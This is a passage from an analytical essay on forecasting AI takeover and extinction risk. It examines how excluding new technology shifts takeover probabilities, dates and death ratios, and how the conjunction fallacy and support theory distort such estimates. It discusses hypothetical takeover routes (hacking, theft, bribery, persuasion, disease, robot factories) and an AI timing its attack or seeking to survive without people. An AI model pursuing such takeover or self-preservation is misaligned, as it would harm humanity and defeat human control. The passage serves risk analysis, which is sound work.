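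Removing new technology changes both the chance of a takeover and the ratio, which could rise or fall. Without new technology, an AI would probably need human workers for longer and would have less reason to kill them. Its industry might also grow more slowly and do less damage. But Redwood Research expects weaker AI to kill a larger share of people while taking over, because it would find it harder to win without doing so.

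These effects can be large compared with the change in takeover risk. In the invented example with independent routes, a 15% chance of takeover and a 25% ratio give a 3.75% chance of extinction. Removing new technology lowers the chance of takeover to 10%. Extinction risk would then fall to 1% if the ratio fell to 10%, but rise to 4% if the ratio rose to 40%. The second outcome seems less likely, since the deadliest weapons in published stories depend on new science themselves, but we can't rule it out by arithmetic. A forecaster who has thought only about takeover should not assume that extinction risk falls by the same proportion.

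### What happens to the dates

A takeover becomes possible as soon as either kind of tool is good enough:

date a takeover becomes possible = the earlier of (date ordinary means suffice, date new technology suffices)

Ruling out new technology can delay the earliest date at which an AI takeover is possible or leave it unchanged, but can't bring it forward. If ordinary means would suffice in 2035 and new technology would suffice in 2032, ruling out new technology delays that date by three years. It makes no difference if the new technology would not be ready until 2040.

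Real dates are uncertain, so a route that is usually slower may sometimes come first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary means have a 10% chance of becoming sufficient each year and new technology has an independent 5% chance. The chance that at least one becomes sufficient in a given year is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

| | Both routes | Ordinary means only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that takeover becomes possible within 3 years | 37% | 27% |
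| Chance within 10 years | 79% | 65% |
| Median wait | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |

Removing new technology lowers the three-year figure by more than a quarter. Over a century, the figures with and without new technology would both be almost 100%. A delay can therefore greatly lower an estimate with a short deadline, like Christiano's, while hardly affecting an estimate for 2100. When a forecaster lowers a three-year estimate, it could mean that they think takeover is less likely overall, or only that they expect it later.

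The rule is about when an AI could succeed, which may differ from when it acts. An AI that expected to have nanotechnology next year might wait for it, but if it knew it would never have nanotechnology, it might attack now by ordinary means. Losing an option could therefore make an AI attempt a takeover sooner, though the attempt would be less likely to work.

Removing new technology could delay takeover only slightly. If AI systems gain power mainly through offices, networks and armies that people hand to them, as in *AI 2027*, the date depends on how capable the AI is and how quickly people adopt it. Ruling out nanotechnology would then delay takeover only if nanotechnology would otherwise have arrived before that date.

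Removing new technology could delay extinction much longer than takeover, at least if the AI wants to survive. To survive without people, it would need either an industry that runs on robots or some new technology that replaces one. If superintelligence could develop self-copying machines in two years, but robots would need twelve to take over the necessary work, removing the machines from the scenario would delay extinction by ten years and might not delay a takeover at all. Cotra expects AI to manage without people in about ten years and Lee expects it in about fifty, though Cotra's forecast includes a route through new biology.

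A delay may also change the probability of takeover. Ten more years would give people time to replace ventilation systems, study AI's goals and reverse decisions they regretted, but they could also become more dependent on AI during that time.

### Detailed stories feel too likely

Psychologists have found two errors that bear directly on scenarios of this kind. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, showed that people often judge a detailed event more probable than a simpler event that includes it. Participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

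Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the longer story more convincing.

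Takeover stories can mislead readers in the same way, and dropping nanotechnology can make this worse. The new story may replace one step that readers find hard to believe with hacking, theft, recruitment, bribery and a robot factory, each of which sounds familiar. But if a plan has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of working given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan works only about 11% of the time. The new story may be more likely than the old one, but readers can't tell that from how familiar its steps sound.

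### Lists of routes raise the total

Tversky and Derek Koehler described the other error in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students about the causes of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% for the whole category to 53% when students judged accidents, murder and other unnatural causes separately.

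The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so listing the parts made one estimate more accurate and the other less accurate. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, but it raises their total even when they had forgotten none.

A forecaster who thinks about AI takeover in general might say 10%. If the same forecaster is shown six routes, such as hacking, money, persuasion, disease, robots and gradual delegation, they might give each 5%, which adds up to 30%. Adding the figures overstates the total if one takeover could use several of the routes. If all six were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, and it would be lower if the same safeguard could stop several of them.

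Dividing a single path into stages tends to lower the estimate of its probability, as Harms warned, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his own method may have this problem. He therefore restated his argument with fewer stages, and again in terms of things going well. But he points out that using very few stages can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Carlsmith mentions another bias, which changing the format would not remove. He talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom took up the subject because it worries them. Many people who publish estimates took it up for the same reason, while a panel of sceptics may have spent little time on it because they doubted the risk from the start.

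A survey could measure how much the format of the question affects estimates. It could put the same takeover question to three randomly chosen groups, asking one for a single probability, another for a probability for each route, and the last for a probability for each stage. If the groups' totals differed by a factor of five, the difference would be larger than the change most forecasters should expect from removing new technology, and nobody could learn much about the technology by comparing forecasters' totals.
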